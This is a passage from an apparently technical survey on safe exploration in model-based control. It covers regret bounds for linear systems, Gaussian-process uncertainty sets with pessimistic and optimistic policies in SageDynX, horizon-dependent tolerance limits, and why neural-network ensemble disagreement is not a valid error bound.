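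Their agent adds noise for a number of steps proportional to $\ln T$, then follows the plug-in controller without noise. If the condition holds, its expected regret is at most of order $\ln^2 T$. The noisy phase has to grow with $T$ because a bad estimate could make the agent return permanently to its safe initial controller, which would add regret proportional to $T$. The agent therefore keeps the probability of this below $1/T^2$. They also prove that the $\sqrt T$ limit applies again near systems where the condition fails, even if the objective does not penalize control.

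### Nonlinear dynamics

A linear model has finitely many unknown parameters. For nonlinear systems, an agent can instead use a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Given observations, the process provides a mean prediction and a standard deviation for every state-control pair. The standard deviation is small near the data and large far from them.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) builds an uncertainty set of all functions that stay within $\sqrt\beta$ standard deviations of the model's mean prediction. The functions must meet this condition now and at every earlier update, so the set never grows. Assuming the true dynamics satisfy a smoothness condition with a known bound on their complexity, the set contains them at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. For a bound of 1, a state with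 four components and $\delta = 0.05$, $\sqrt\beta$ starts at about 4 and grows with the data.

Their agent must never leave a permitted region, such as a race track, and it has no resets. It starts in a small safe set where a known controller can keep it indefinitely. From there it distinguishes two sets of policies:

- A policy is in the *pessimistic set* if it obeys the constraints and ends in the safe set under *every* plausible dynamics.
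- A policy is in the *optimistic set* if it does so, with a small margin $\epsilon$, under *at least one* plausible dynamics.

The agent executes only pessimistic policies. To explore, it looks for a pessimistic policy that would reach a poorly understood state under some plausible dynamics. If the prediction is right, the agent reaches that state and learns from it. If the agent ends up far from the predicted path, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the data from those steps correct it.

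SageDynX also takes rewards into account. It calculates the highest reward that any optimistic policy could earn and a lower bound on the reward of the best pessimistic one. The difference between them is the certificate $U - L$ from the section on measurement, with safety constraints added. The agent stops exploring when this difference is at most $K\epsilon$, for a constant $K$ above 10. Otherwise, it explores near the path that looks most rewarding and updates the model. It always keeps a safe way back but does not have to return between updates.

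With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent never violates a constraint, stops after a bounded number of updates, and ends with a policy within $K\epsilon$ of the benchmark. The benchmark is the best policy that keeps a margin of $\epsilon$, returns to the safe set, and is connected to the initial safe policies by a continuous path of safe policies. The theorem assumes that the agent already knows the dynamics inside the safe set fairly accurately. If the best race line lies beyond a region that the agent cannot cross safely, the agent never finds it, so its gap to an unrestricted oracle may never close.

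The tolerance also has a minimum that depends on the noise and grows quickly with the planning horizon. Suppose a small error in the state can grow by 10% per step, the noise is at most 0.01, and the goal is to take measurements where the model's uncertainty exceeds 0.01. If the uncertainty changes no faster than the state does, the agent has to look for states with a predicted uncertainty of at least 1.16 for a horizon of 20 steps, and 23 for 50 steps. The lower bound on reward also gets looser quickly as the horizon grows. If rewards change no faster than the state, a uniform uncertainty of 0.01 lowers the 20-step forecast by 4.3.

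Prajapat and colleagues demonstrated the method on car racing and on drone navigation with aerodynamic effects, and reported that it converged quickly to near-optimal behaviour while remaining safe. Their implementation restricts the policies to a simple form and represents the uncertainty set by a finite sample of functions.

### Neural-network models

Agents with neural-network models usually train several networks on the same data and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty where the networks disagree. Prajapat and colleagues say their framework works with any model that has a valid error bound and whose uncertainty falls fast enough as data accumulates. Disagreement between networks does not generally provide such a bound, because networks can agree on a wrong prediction.

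An ensemble can fail on the lucky routes for the same reason as the chi-square set. If each network learns from its own random resample of the log, and a bad route succeeded on all five of its logged trips, every network whose resample includes that route predicts a reward of 1. Their disagreement is zero, so the agent applies no penalty and takes the bad route. A robust policy planned against such an ensemble still has a promised value, but this value is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the policy's true value.

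The size of the gap then has to be measured. Researchers have compared PPO and TD3 with known optima, but both learn policies without a model of the dynamics, so their curves do not show what pessimistic planning with a learned model achieves. Fujinami and colleagues tested a milder form of caution on a pendulum, a nonlinear system. Using 100 random seeds, they compared a planner that treats the estimated model as correct with one that minimises the average cost over models sampled around it. The averaging planner had lower costs when data were scarce, and the two later improved at the same rate, as in the linear system. They did not test a worst-case planner, which is much harder to compute for nonlinear systems.
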